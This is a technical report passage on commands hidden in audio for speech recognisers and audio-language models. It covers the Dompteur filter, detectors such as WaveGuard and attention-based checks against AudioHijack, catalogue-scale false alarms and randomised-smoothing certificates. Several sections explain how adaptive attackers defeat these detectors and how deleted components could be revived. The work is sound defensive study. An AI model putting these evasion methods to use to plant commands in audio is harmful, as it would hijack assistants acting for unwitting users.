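Before testing any attacks, Eisenhofer and colleagues checked whether an ordinary recogniser depends on sound below the masking threshold. They ran 333 recorded sentences, about 42 minutes of speech, through the filter at a margin of zero and gave them to Kaldi and to two retrained versions. Each figure comes from the best of three training runs.

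| Recogniser | Unfiltered speech | Speech with inaudible sound removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Kaldi | 5.90% | 8.74% |
| Retrained, masking filter only | 6.20% | 6.50% |
| Retrained, masking filter and band limit | 6.33% | 6.10% |

Removing sound that people supposedly can't hear made ordinary Kaldi produce almost 50% more errors. The retrained versions made nearly the same number of errors with or without that sound.

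The 2.84-point rise probably overstates how much information the inaudible sound contains. Deleting components leaves holes in the spectrum that were absent from ordinary Kaldi's training data, and these might cause errors even if the deleted sound contained nothing useful. Retraining removes this problem. With the masking filter alone, the retrained recogniser had an error rate of 6.50% on filtered speech, 0.6 points above ordinary Kaldi on unfiltered speech. So perhaps a fifth of the rise came from lost information and the rest from unfamiliar input. The distinction matters less for security, because an attacker can exploit either kind of sensitivity.

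### Adaptive attacks on speech

The attacker in the main tests had full access to Dompteur, including its filters, and could make the perturbation as loud as necessary. Eisenhofer and colleagues used the same command and step sizes as in their tests on undefended Kaldi, and kept the quietest successful perturbation for each of 50 recordings. The segmental ratio in the table is the signal-to-noise ratio averaged over 16-millisecond segments.

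| Margin | Attacks that worked | Average segmental ratio of successes | Word error rate on ordinary speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Kaldi | 50 of 50 | 5.80 dB | 5.90% |
| 0 dB | 50 of 50 | 3.36 dB | 6.10% |
| 3 dB | 50 of 50 | 0.85 dB | 6.13% |
| 6 dB | 46 of 50 | −4.71 dB | 6.45% |
| 9 dB | 27 of 50 | −7.14 dB | 6.68% |
| 12 dB | 2 of 50 | −15.62 dB | 7.37% |
| 13 dB | 2 of 50 | −13.71 dB | 7.74% |
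| 14 dB | 0 of 50 | – | 7.83% |

At a margin of zero, every attack worked and needed less than twice the noise energy needed against undefended Kaldi. The defence became effective only as the margin rose, which also reduced accuracy on ordinary speech. At 12 dB, the recogniser made about 25% more errors on ordinary speech than undefended Kaldi, and the two attacks that worked needed noise with roughly 36 times the energy of the speech.

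The paper's introduction reports an average of 24.33 dB of added noise, which is the difference between the −15.62 dB in the table and 8.71 dB, the average for attacks on undefended Kaldi that used masking. The −15.62 dB is an average over just two recordings, so the drop in the number of successful attacks is better evidence that the defence works than the noise in those two.

The original masking attack from 2018 produced no working commands against Dompteur. So the filter removes the inaudible sound that attack relied on, and the attacks that succeeded had to work without the original attack's masking limits.

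Failure at 14 dB doesn't prove that no attack exists. Eisenhofer and colleagues say that other combinations of text and recording might work. Their search also treated deleted components as permanently deleted at each step, so it never looked for ways to bring one back. If the song has 44 dB at a frequency where the cutoff is 44.6 dB, Dompteur deletes that component. Adding a sound of only 23 dB, with its peaks aligned to the song's, raises the total to about 44.7 dB, and the recogniser then receives all of it. A search that deliberately switched components on and off might do better. It is worth trying because, with neural codecs, a better model of the defence largely undid the apparent protection.

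The margins are hard to carry over to other systems. By model 1's formulas, a 70 dB tone at 1 kHz is 8.4 dB above its own threshold, so a 12 dB margin would delete the tone, along with most of a singer's or speaker's voice. A recogniser left with so little sound could hardly have an error rate of 7.37%. Dompteur's computed thresholds must therefore be lower than those the formulas give, and 12 dB in this implementation may correspond to a different margin in another.

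### The music results

The same attack on 50 pieces of music and 50 recordings of birdsong gave:

| Margin | Music: attacks that worked | Music: segmental ratio | Birdsong: attacks that worked | Birdsong: segmental ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | 50 of 50 | 26.35 dB | 50 of 50 | 9.58 dB |
| 6 dB | 45 of 50 | 16.03 dB | 31 of 50 | −2.15 dB |
| 12 dB | 3 of 50 | 1.94 dB | 5 of 50 | −12.25 dB |

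With music and a margin of zero, the defence did not help. All 50 attacks worked, whereas 45 of 50 had worked on undefended Kaldi, at an average of 23.26 dB. The perturbations used against the defended system were also about 3 dB quieter relative to the music, though the two averages cover slightly different sets of pieces.

This result counts against using the exact masking threshold as the boundary between what a recogniser may use and what it must ignore. One reason for the result is that an attacker who ignores masking isn't limited to sound below the threshold. In the 2018 experiments, such perturbations exceeded the threshold in music by 4.9 dB on average, so removing the sound below it may hinder the attacker very little.

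The filter also tests the wrong quantity, because a masking budget limits the perturbation, but Dompteur receives only the sum of the song and the perturbation. Where the song is well above the threshold, Dompteur keeps the whole component, including any inaudible change to it. At 1 kHz in the example, the attacker could still make the 70 dB tone up to 2.8 dB louder or 4.2 dB quieter by adding sound exactly at the threshold.

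Finally, a component 1 dB above the masking threshold reaches the recogniser at full strength, but many listeners will still miss it, particularly in a song they are hearing for the first time. Adding a margin, so that the recogniser also discards sounds slightly above the threshold, would remove such components, but it would also delete sounds that people can hear and that the recogniser could have used.

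At 12 dB, only 3 of the 50 attacks on music worked, with a segmental ratio of 1.94 dB. Eisenhofer and colleagues found the absolute amount of added noise similar to that in speech, and the samples sounded about equally distorted. They explain that the ratio looks much better for the attacker than the −15.62 dB for speech because music varies more in loudness.

The ratio is also close to the 1.3 to 1.7 dB of CommanderSong's loudspeaker versions, although those figures aren't segmental averages. Listeners to those songs tended to blame the equipment for the noise, so Dompteur could make a command clearly audible without making anyone suspect an attack. Eisenhofer and colleagues consider the work unfinished, and eventually want a recogniser that can only be fooled by changes so extensive that a person would hear the command too.

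### The test with 355 listeners

Eisenhofer and colleagues then ran a MUSHRA listening test on Amazon Mechanical Turk with 355 people, who used computers with headphones or loudspeakers. The test used two sets of clips each for speech, music and birdsong. Each set contained the hidden original, a masked attack on ordinary Kaldi, attacks on Dompteur at margins of 0, 6 and 12 dB, and a deliberately noisier anchor.

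Ratings depended strongly on which version people heard. The version and the listener's age, gender and first language together accounted for about 76% of the variation in ratings for music, 82% for speech and 69% for birdsong. Headphone users gave slightly higher ratings overall, but the difference was tiny for music. The researchers conclude that Dompteur makes attacks clearly perceptible.

That is probably right at the larger margins, but the main statistical test supports it only weakly. The test checked whether ratings differed among all six versions, including the original and a deliberately noisy clip. Those two would have produced a difference even if every attack on Dompteur had sounded perfect. Comparing each margin with the original and with the attack on Kaldi would be a more direct test, but the ratings for individual versions appear only in charts.

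The choice of music also limits the result. A piece qualified only if attacks on it had worked against all four recognisers. Just three pieces met that condition for Dompteur at 12 dB, and just three for the masked attack on Kaldi, so the two music sets came from at most three candidates. The researchers picked the ones with the least noise at 12 dB, which made the test harder for their defence. The 355 participants therefore judged two unusually easy carriers, and their ratings are weak evidence about other songs.

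Like the earlier MUSHRA test, this one leaves open how many people would notice anything without the original to compare.

### Since Dompteur

A search found no independent replication of Dompteur and no test of its design on Whisper or an audio-language model, though either may exist. The closest substitutes are the recent codec studies, which put a codec in front of an existing model without retraining it. Dompteur's results suggest that retraining matters, because it let the recogniser discard inaudible sound with little loss of accuracy.

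Retraining would also be the main obstacle today. The filter takes almost no computation to run, but Whisper was trained on more than 8,000 times as much audio as Dompteur's recogniser. Eisenhofer and colleagues suggest that adapting an already trained model might be less demanding, but they left this for later work. An audio-language model might also lose more than a speech recogniser does. It may have to identify an instrument or describe a recording as well as transcribe words, and a 12 dB margin deletes quiet but audible detail that such tasks could need.

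## Can masking thresholds detect a hidden command in a song?

Dompteur uses masking thresholds to discard sound before recognition. A music service might want to use the same thresholds to find altered songs in its catalogue. The measurements it can make depend on whether it also has the original songs.

### Subtracting the original

If the service has the original song, it can subtract that from the altered version to get the perturbation, δ = x′ − x. It can then compute the masking threshold from the original and find the noise-to-mask ratio at each moment and frequency. PEAQ, the automated alternative to a listening test, makes this kind of comparison, and ITU's *Method for objective measurements of perceived audio quality* (2023) is its current specification.

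The two recordings have to line up in time before one is subtracted from the other. A delay of half a millisecond is enough to give a 1 kHz tone a ratio of about +14 dB, as in the earlier example. A three-minute song sped up by 1% ends 1.8 seconds early, and subtracting the original gives a meaningless result. *A time-scale modification dataset with subjective quality labels* (2020) notes that PEAQ can't be applied directly to such recordings, and works around this by stretching the original's spectrum to the same length.

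The detector also has to summarise thousands of ratios, and an average like PEAQ's can hide a short command. Suppose a three-second command in a three-minute song has a ratio of +6 dB, while compression noise gives −10 dB everywhere else. The mean is then −7.8 dB, which looks harmless. PEAQ's count of frames above 1.5 dB would include the three seconds, but they make up only 1.7% of the song.

Even a perfect measurement shows only that the song has changed. Plenty of innocent changes leave a difference too:

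| Change to the song | Noise-to-mask ratio against the original |
|---|---|
| Volume raised by 1 dB | −13 dB for noise-like music, +5 dB for a pure tone (Johnston's gaps at 1 kHz) |
| MP3 compression | At or below 0 dB with enough bits, above 0 dB in places at low bit rates |
| Watermark | Below 0 dB if the designer enforced a masking threshold, otherwise possibly higher |
| Added reverberation, from a producer or an attacker | Probably well above 0 dB |
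| Command hidden by masking | At or below 0 dB if the attacker fully succeeds |

An alarm set at 0 dB would flag many remastered songs and miss the best-hidden commands. An alarm set low enough to catch those commands would also flag copies that someone had merely compressed or watermarked. A command probably lasts a few seconds and uses mostly the frequencies of speech, which might help identify it, but a sound engineer who turns up the singer for one line makes the same kind of change.

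Comparing a file bit by bit with the original is enough to detect a change. A masking threshold adds an estimate of whether people would hear it.

### When only the altered song is available

Quality measures that work without the original recording agree less well with listeners, according to *A novel fuzzy logic-based metric for audio quality assessment* (2019). The problem is worse for hidden commands because the detector has to compute the masking threshold from the altered song, where the perturbation counts as a masker.

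Attackers can compute the masking threshold from the original audio. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, the attack computes the threshold once, before changing the audio, and keeps it fixed throughout the search.

The 70 dB tone at 1 kHz shows how large the error can be. Model 1's formulas give a threshold of 44.6 dB at 1,160 Hz for this tone. Suppose an attacker adds a second tone there at 54 dB, which is 9.4 dB above the threshold and probably audible. A detector that has only the altered song treats the added tone as another masker with its own threshold of 45.4 dB, 8.6 dB below the tone's level. Adding the two thresholds as energies gives 48.0 dB, so the added tone appears to be only 6.0 dB above the threshold.

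| Level of added tone at 1,160 Hz | Ratio using the original's threshold | Ratio using the altered song's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 44 dB | −0.6 dB | −1.1 dB |
| 54 dB | +9.4 dB | +6.0 dB |
| 64 dB | +19.4 dB | +8.3 dB |

The ratio in the last column cannot exceed 8.6 dB, however loud the added tone is, because the masking threshold produced by the tone itself rises with it. For added noise at the same frequency, the limit would be about 3.7 dB.

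Some simpler models can't detect a hidden command at all. *An automatic mixing speech enhancement system for multi-track audio* (2024) describes a model that sets the threshold a fixed offset below the energy in each critical band. If an attacker raises the energy in a band by 5 dB, the threshold also rises by 5 dB, so the gap between them doesn't change.

All these figures also depend on knowing which sound the attacker added. In practice, a detector picks up a loud tone and a quieter one, which could just as well be two piano notes. Sound below the threshold isn't evidence of a hidden command either, since untouched music contains plenty of it. In this example, the original song already had 30 dB at 1,160 Hz, well below the threshold.

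### Comparing two transcripts

A more practical method is to transcribe the song, remove the inaudible sound, transcribe it again and flag the song if the text changes a lot. This doesn't require the original. It relies on hidden commands being fragile, while ordinary speech should survive small changes to the recording. With *g* as the change to the recording, *d* as the difference between two texts and *t* as the alarm level, the detector flags x′ if

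d(F(x′), F(g(x′))) > t

Compression was an early choice for *g*. In 2018, Rajaratnam and colleagues tried it on their recogniser of ten spoken words. They tested 1,800 altered clips and 1,800 ordinary ones, and flagged any clip whose label changed after compression. Recall is the share of altered clips that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged clips that are altered.

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
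|---|---|---|
| MP3 | 93.7% | 70.7% |
| AAC | 95.0% | 81.2% |
| Opus | 94.5% | 81.8% |
| Speex | 93.7% | 88.5% |
| Vote among six methods, with the alarm level learned from examples | 93.5% | 91.2% |

MP3 and AAC, the two codecs built around masking thresholds for music, had the lowest recall of the four. Speex, which models speech, did best. The attack wasn't designed to stay below a masking threshold, so these results are weak evidence of how well MP3 would expose a masked command.

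*WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to full sentences, measuring the difference between the two transcripts in characters. It tried five changes to the recording. The three simplest were lowering the sampling rate and restoring it, rounding each sample to 6 bits, and filtering out high and low frequencies. The fourth reduced the recording to a mel spectrogram, with energies pooled into 80 bands much as a recogniser does, and rebuilt the sound from that. The fifth, linear predictive coding (LPC), keeps a rough description of the speaker's vocal tract and fills in the rest with noise.

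The researchers scored each version by its area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen altered clip a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Unlike precision and recall, the AUC doesn't depend on the score at which the detector raises an alarm.

All five changes detected the masking attack from *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* with an AUC of 1.00. They also recovered the original words more accurately than for any other attack tested. In one example, the recogniser transcribed the altered clip as "hey google", but four of the five changes restored the original sentence, "this is no place for you". Masked commands therefore seem especially fragile, at least when the attacker doesn't expect the test.

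None of these experiments used songs. A recogniser trained on speech probably transcribes singing less reliably, so its text could change after compression even if nobody has tampered with the song. Andronic and colleagues found a similar problem with noisy speech. When they mixed in other voices 10 dB quieter than the speaker, severe MP3 compression raised the character error rate from 35.8% to 48.2%. The transcripts from before and after compression must therefore have differed by at least 12% of the reference text on average, even though there was no attack. LPC may do even worse on music because it is based on a model of the vocal tract, which doesn't describe how an instrument such as a guitar makes sound.

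A detector that deletes everything below the masking threshold and compares the transcripts before and after would also miss an attack that had already deleted those sounds. Wu and Rajan garbled transcripts by deleting the masked components of speech. The detector changes almost nothing in such a recording, so both transcripts are wrong in the same way. Wu and Rajan tested WaveGuard on four versions of their attack, two of which raised masked components instead of deleting them, and its AUC was only 0.52 to 0.56.

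WaveGuard also scored 0.67 in Wu and Rajan's test of an older attack on DeepSpeech, while Hussain and colleagues had reported 0.99 to 1.00 against the same attack. The choice of target text may explain much of this gap. Wu and Rajan used the garbled transcripts from their own method as the older attack's targets, and these were fairly close to the original sentences. A planted command normally has nothing to do with the original words, so it should be easier to detect.

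### Attackers who expect the comparison

An attacker who knows about the comparison can look for a perturbation that produces the command both before and after the change. Hussain and colleagues tested this attack against their own detector, with DeepSpeech as the recogniser. They did not use a masking threshold to limit the perturbation, but at first they capped its peaks at 500, on a scale where the loudest possible sample is 32,768.

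| Change before the second transcription | AUC, masking attack unaware of the detector | AUC, attacker who expects it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower sampling rate | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Rounding to 6 bits | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Filtering | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Mel spectrogram | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| LPC | 1.00 | 0.94 |

An AUC of 0.11 is worse than guessing. It means the altered clips' transcripts were usually more stable than those of the clean clips.

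The mel spectrogram and LPC remained effective until the researchers raised the cap to 4,000. The AUC then fell to 0.48 for the mel spectrogram and 0.21 for LPC, but the perturbations peaked about 15 to 17 dB below the loudest point of the speech, which Hussain and colleagues describe as clearly audible. The detector therefore made the attack much easier for a person to notice, though this helps only if someone is listening.

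Other comparisons have had similar results. *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (2018) proposed transcribing the first part of a clip alone and checking that the result matched the start of the full transcript. The paper's tests suggested that this method resisted adaptive attackers. *WaveGuard* reports that the attack in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) fooled the method every time.

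The newest version changes the recogniser instead of the sound. In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) run the same model with three number formats, which round its calculations differently, and compare the transcripts. One attack they tested used a masking penalty and planted sentences in speech for several recognisers, including versions of Whisper. The AUC for detecting this attack ranged from 0.63 to 0.98 across recognisers, and from 0.77 to 0.84 for Whisper.

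DistriBlock, an earlier detector that measures the recogniser's uncertainty about each piece of text, did better in the same study, with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.99 on a mixture of masked and unmasked attacks. But when Pizarro and colleagues designed attacks against each detector, using German speech, the AUC fell to about 0.48 for the number-format comparison and 0.69 for DistriBlock. They say all existing detectors share this weakness.

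Combining the two methods made adaptive attacks louder but no easier to detect automatically. In one combination, the average segmental signal-to-noise ratio was between −0.5 and 3.6 dB, compared with 17 to 19 dB for attacks on the number-format comparison alone. Pizarro and colleagues conclude that such attacks are easy to detect by ear.

### Detecting AudioHijack

AudioHijack, the reverberation attack on audio-language models, is a harder test for these methods because it doesn't depend on masking. Chen and colleagues adapted four of WaveGuard's audio changes to detect it: rounding, resampling, filtering and LPC. Because an audio-language model writes an answer instead of a transcript, they compared the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs rather than using the character count. All four versions had an AUC below 0.6.

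The researchers suggest that the distortions don't remove the reverberation effectively and that the new comparison is unstable. If the comparison is unstable, some of the failure may come from the adaptation rather than from WaveGuard's basic idea. They didn't report a result for the mel spectrogram, which was the strongest option against adaptive attackers in 2021.

A method that hides part of the audio from the model worked better. It removes some of the units that represent the sound inside the model and measures how much the output probabilities change. Its AUC was 0.71 to 0.85, but its equal error rate was 21% to 36%, so at the threshold where it misses attacks as often as it raises false alarms, it would wrongly flag at least a fifth of clean clips. Asking the model whether its answer matched the user's request caught only 28% of attacks, with 4% false alarms. This check mostly missed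 answers such as "I can't help with that", which look like ordinary refusals.

The best detector compared the weight, or attention, that the model gives to the audio with the weight it gives to the user's request. Chen and colleagues took the difference in every layer of the model, reduced these differences to a few numbers and trained a simple classifier on them to separate altered clips from clean ones.

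| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Attacker who expects the detector | 0.90 | 0.69 |

The attention detector probably did better because it measures a shift in attention that the attack depends on. For AudioHijack to work with requests it wasn't prepared for, the audio has to outweigh whatever the user asked. The sound itself can take many forms, and an extra echo is not unusual in a song. An attacker can reduce the shift in attention, but doing so weakens the attack a little.

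AudioHijack is also unusually easy for this detector to catch, because its search is designed to increase the model's attention to the audio. A different attack might be harder to detect. The detector needs access to the model's internals and a user request to compare with the audio, so a music service couldn't scan a song once on behalf of every assistant that might later process it. The detector is better suited to the company running the assistant, which can check each request as it arrives.

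### Finding 1,000 songs among 100 million

These studies tested detectors on roughly equal numbers of altered and clean recordings, or gave scores that ignore the proportions. Real catalogues contain overwhelmingly clean songs. Suppose a service has 100 million tracks, of which 1,000 contain hidden commands, and its detector catches 90% of them with a false-alarm rate of 1%:

- True alerts: 1,000 × 0.90 = 900
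- False alerts: 99,999,000 × 0.01 = 999,990

Only about one flagged song in 1,100 has actually been altered. Checking each one for five minutes would take more than 80,000 hours. The detector is still somewhat useful, because a flagged song is about 90 times as likely to be altered as a song picked at random, but that isn't enough to justify removing the song.

For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0009%. The published detectors have much higher rates. Rajaratnam and colleagues' precision and recall imply that MP3 compression falsely flagged about 5% of clean clips. If Chen and colleagues used equal numbers of clean and altered clips, their attention detector had a false-alarm rate of about 2%, rising to 8% against the adaptive attacker.

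Hussain and colleagues recognised the problem and reported that WaveGuard could catch nearly all of the non-adaptive targeted attacks with no false alarms, but they had only 100 clean clips. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3%, which would mean three million false alerts in this catalogue. Showing that the rate is below nine in a million would take more than 300,000 clean songs without a false alarm.

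If a second detector had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, running it on the flagged songs would cut the alerts to 810 real ones and about 10,000 false ones. A third would leave 729 real alerts and 100 false ones. But the detectors' mistakes are probably related, since a noisy live recording with mumbled vocals could confuse all three.

### Catalogues with verified originals

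A service could reduce false alerts if it had verified originals, such as masters supplied directly by a record label. It could compress each original with its own encoder and check whether the result was identical to the file in its catalogue. Suppose this clears 99% of the tracks and leaves one million, including all 1,000 altered ones. The same detector would produce 900 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so roughly one alert in 12 would be real.

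For the remaining tracks, the service could transcribe both the original and the catalogue copy. If "open the front door" appears only in the copy's transcript, that is much stronger evidence of tampering than any noise-to-mask ratio. Comparing the copy with the original is also better than comparing it with a distorted version of itself, because an attacker can't make the command appear in an original that the service already holds.

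A masking threshold could then help decide how to review the flagged tracks. If the difference is well above the threshold, a person can listen to it and may recognise a remaster or an added effect. If it is below the threshold, listening probably won't help, and the service would need to test the track on more machines. When the original is available, though, replacing the suspicious copy would often be simpler.

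None of this helps with new songs, remixes, live recordings or videos with background music, which may have no verified original. If an attacker releases their own song with a command already in it, there is no published version without the command to compare it with.

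## Can masking thresholds certify that a song is safe?

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation in a stated set can change a model's output. For commands hidden in music, the obvious set is the masking budget, *B*(*x*), which contains every perturbation at or below the song's masking threshold.

Two claims are easy to confuse here. One is that no listener will hear a particular change to a song. This is a prediction about people, and only listening tests can check it. The other is that no inaudible change can alter what a machine does with the song:

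F(x + δ) = F(x) for every δ in B(x)

To certify that a song is safe, we need a proof about the speech recognizer that covers every change to the audio within the allowed budget. Failed attacks, such as those that Eisenhofer and colleagues tried on Dompteur at a 14 dB margin, are not such a proof.

A change to a song can be inaudible and still affect a program. For example, a program could open the front door whenever the last bit of a file's first sample is 1. Nobody would hear that bit change, but the program would respond to it every time. Real recognisers aren't so crude, but ordinary Kaldi also made more errors when Dompteur's filter removed supposedly inaudible sound.

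Even a complete proof would cover only one recogniser, and any update to that recogniser would require a new proof. The proof also wouldn't help if the original song already contained a command, because it would show only that the recogniser's output stays the same.

### Randomised smoothing

The most widely used way to certify large networks is randomised smoothing, which replaces a single run of the model with a vote:

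1. Make many copies of the recording and add fresh random noise to every sample of each copy. The noise follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the model on each copy and count the outputs.
3. Return the most common output.
4. From the counts, calculate a cautious lower estimate, p, of how often the model gives that output under such noise.
5. If p is above one half, calculate the certified radius:

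R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the bell curve, in standard deviations above the mean, that has a share p of the curve below it. It is 0 for 50% and about 2.33 for 99%. No perturbation δ with a norm ‖δ‖ below R can change which output wins. The norm is the square root of the sum of the perturbation's squared samples, so it measures the perturbation's total size.

The proof works because the noisy copies of two similar recordings overlap. If δ is small compared with σ, a given noisy copy could almost as easily have come from x + δ as from x, so the model can't treat the two groups very differently. In the worst case, the winner's share falls from p to

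Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖ / σ)

where Φ is the share of the bell curve below a given point. With σ = 0.02 and p = 99%, a perturbation of norm 0.03 can lower the share to about 80% at most. At a norm of 0.047 the share could reach 50%, and the guarantee ends. As *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes, such bounds hold whatever the model's architecture. There is a small chance that the estimate of p is too high, which the person running the test sets in advance, often at one in a thousand.

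### A radius 60 times too small

We can compare the formula with the size of a hidden command. A five-second clip at 16 kHz has 80,000 samples. If its root-mean-square (RMS) level is 0.1, on a scale where the largest possible sample is 1, its norm is 0.1 × √80,000, or about 28.3. Xie and colleagues treat a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB as a realistic limit for an attacker. At that ratio, the perturbation's norm is a tenth of the clip's, or about 2.8.

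| | Norm |
|---|---|
| The clip | 28.3 |
| Perturbation at 13.6 dB, as in the "13dB Miracle" | 5.9 |
| Noise that the defender adds to each copy, σ = 0.02 | 5.7 |
| Perturbation at 20 dB | 2.83 |
| Certified radius with 99% agreement | 0.047 |

The certified radius is about 60 times smaller than the perturbation at 20 dB. These figures are illustrative because the 99% is an assumption and a song's real masking budget may be larger or smaller than that perturbation.

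The defender's noise has twice the norm of the attacker's perturbation, but the guarantee covers only perturbations far smaller than the attacker's. This is because the noise spreads over 80,000 independent directions, one per audio sample, and is only about 0.02 in each, while an attacker can put the whole perturbation into the single direction that most affects the model.

Certifying a norm of 2.83 with 99% agreement would take noise with σ = 1.22. That noise is about 22 dB louder than the song, so the model could detect little else and would be very unlikely to give the same output 99% of the time. Schwarzer and colleagues found a milder version of this problem with speech denoisers. Adding random noise gave reasonable protection only when it was loud enough to damage the denoisers' normal performance, even against an attacker that didn't try to adapt.

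The certified set also has the wrong shape. It extends equally far in every direction, so it includes some audible sounds and leaves out most of the inaudible ones. An attacker could use the whole radius of 0.047 on a 25-millisecond beep. If a full-scale tone plays at 90 dB SPL, the beep would play at about 40 dB SPL, which is easy to hear during a pause in the music.

### Proofs for sound classifiers

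In *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) computed certificates for two small networks, using 10,000 noisy copies of each audio clip. One network recognises spoken keywords in one-second clips, and the other identifies environmental sounds in five-second clips.

With σ = 0.02, the keyword classifier gave the right answer with a proven radius for 92.1% of clips, and the environmental sound classifier did so for 65.5%. The median radius was 0.064 for both. A perturbation of that size is 66 dB below the keyword recordings and 73 dB below the environmental sounds. By Johnston's formula, the masking threshold near 1 kHz is only 5.5 to 23.5 dB below the music, so these proofs cover a tiny part of the perturbation that masking typically allows.

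The limit may come from the number of noisy copies rather than from the classifiers. A radius of 0.064 is 3.2 times the noise level, the most that can be certified with 10,000 copies at the study's confidence level, even if every copy gets the same label. Certifying a radius of five times the noise level would take about 24 million copies. Louder noise increases the radius with less computation, and accuracy on keywords hardly fell when the noise rose eightfold, from 0.0025 to 0.02. But even if the noise were as loud as the recording and all 10,000 copies got the same label, the certificate for a one-second clip would cover only perturbations at least 32 dB quieter than the recording.

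Park and colleagues mainly worry that people may misread what a certificate covers. The proof applies only to changes in whichever signal the noise is added to, either the waveform or the log energies that the network receives, and a small change in one can be a large change in the other. On environmental sounds, adding noise to the log energies raised the certified share from 65.5% to 68.4%, but the two figures describe different guarantees. An inaudible sound can raise a log energy by 14 dB, as in the earlier example with a 70 dB tone, so a certificate for small changes in log energy could easily exclude it.

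Any processing after the noise is also part of the certified system. When the researchers limited samples to the range from −1 to 1 after adding faint noise, the certified share of keywords fell from 92.3% to 80.1%. The published radii imply that the recordings had an RMS level of 1, so this step would have cut off the peaks of the speech itself. That probably explains much of the drop.

### Why transcripts are harder than labels

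A vote soon produces a winner when a keyword classifier chooses from 12 labels, but a recogniser can output any sequence of words. In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, Olivier and Raj (2021) found that 100 noisy copies of a recording typically gave 100 different transcripts, even with their most stable models and noise 15 dB below the speech. No transcript had a majority, so the formula gave no radius.

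They got around this by lining up 16 transcripts and choosing the most common word at each position. They also trained the recogniser, DeepSpeech2, on noisy speech. With σ = 0.02, the system's word error rate on ordinary speech was 12%, compared with 9.7% for the undefended version without noise. An adaptive attacker could still plant sentences, but the perturbation needed about 80 times as much energy, which lowered the signal-to-noise ratio from 27 dB to 8 dB.

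These results are measurements. No proof supports the vote on words, and a better attack might need less noise. Olivier and Raj prove a separate result for a yes-or-no question. They ask whether the transcript of the noisy audio has a word error rate below some limit k against a chosen reference sentence. If the answer is yes with probability p, it remains yes more than half the time for every perturbation smaller than σ Φ⁻¹(p). They didn't compute this radius for any sentence, because each would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

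A limit on word error rate is also a poor fit for songs. If a song has 300 sung words, inserting "open the front door" raises the error rate by only 1.3 percentage points. A certificate that the rate stays below 10% would allow several such commands.

A more useful test would be whether the transcript contains any command that the device would carry out. If 99% of the noisy transcripts contain none, the usual formula gives a radius within which most noisy transcripts will still contain none. The device would then have to act on a majority vote instead of a single transcript, which would take thousands of runs for each clip. This might be practical today for a small recogniser, but the radius would be as small as before.

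Other recent proofs come from outside speech recognition. Park and colleagues cite a 2025 certificate for speaker recognition by Korzh and colleagues. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends smoothing to models that take an image and generate text, the closest parallel to an audio-language model. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee for safety filters when an attacker changes both an image and its accompanying text.

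None of these proofs covers a command hidden in a song. An assistant that listens to a song and can send email combines several kinds of input, writes its answer piece by piece and follows instructions. Systems that do all of this remain difficult to certify as a whole, according to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026).

### Noise shaped like the masking threshold

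A masking budget allows large perturbations under loud notes and tiny ones in pauses, so it seems sensible to shape the defender's noise the same way. Mendes and Hogan (2020) did this for Lingvo in *Defending Against Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples Using Proportional Additive Gaussian Noise*. They argue that norm-based certificates are poorly suited to masked attacks because these attacks concentrate large changes in a few places.

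Their system computes the masking threshold of the incoming recording and adds random amounts in proportion to it. They tested it on the two-stage masking attack from 2019:

| Defence | Word error rate, ordinary speech | Word error rate of attacked speech against the original text |
|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 6.4% | 14.6% |
| Rounding each sample | 4.9% | 10.0% |
| Noise in proportion to the threshold | 3.1% | 19.4% |

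All three defences stopped the attacker's sentences from appearing. Shaped noise did the least harm to ordinary speech but was the worst at recovering the original words. Mendes and Hogan didn't test an adaptive attacker and gave no proof. A proof would be difficult because their noise changes the strength of each frequency component but not its phase, so there is no random noise to protect against changes of phase.

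A proof does exist for shaped noise that covers every direction. Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021), in *ANCER*, give the noise a different standard deviation, σᵢ, in each direction i. The output can't change if

√(Σᵢ (δᵢ / σᵢ)²) < Φ⁻¹(p)

The certified set is now an ellipsoid, a stretched ball that is wide in directions where the noise is strong and narrow where it is weak. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general version that works for other kinds of noise. It also points out that the largest ordinary ball inside the ellipsoid depends on the weakest noise, so a single radius understates the guarantee. For a song, the narrow directions could be the ones where the masking threshold is low and an attacker can change little without being heard anyway.

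Both teams tested their methods on images. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, ANCER raised an average measure of the certified region's size from 1.10 to 1.98 for networks with standard noise training. That is a substantial improvement, by a factor of 1.8, but the example above needs a factor of 60.

For sound, the remaining problem is that an ellipsoid fits a masking budget poorly. The budget limits each frequency component separately, so a perturbation can reach the limit in all of them at once. Suppose the five-second clip has 80,000 components and the noise in each is *c* times the largest amplitude that the threshold allows. A perturbation that reaches all these limits makes the left side of the formula √80,000 / *c*, or 283 / *c*. With 99% agreement, this must be below 2.33, so *c* must be at least 122. The noise would then be about 42 dB above the masking threshold at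 every frequency.

If the whole budget is 20 dB below the song, that noise is about 22 dB louder than the song, just as unshaped noise would be. Copying the threshold's shape moves the noise to different frequencies without reducing its total energy.

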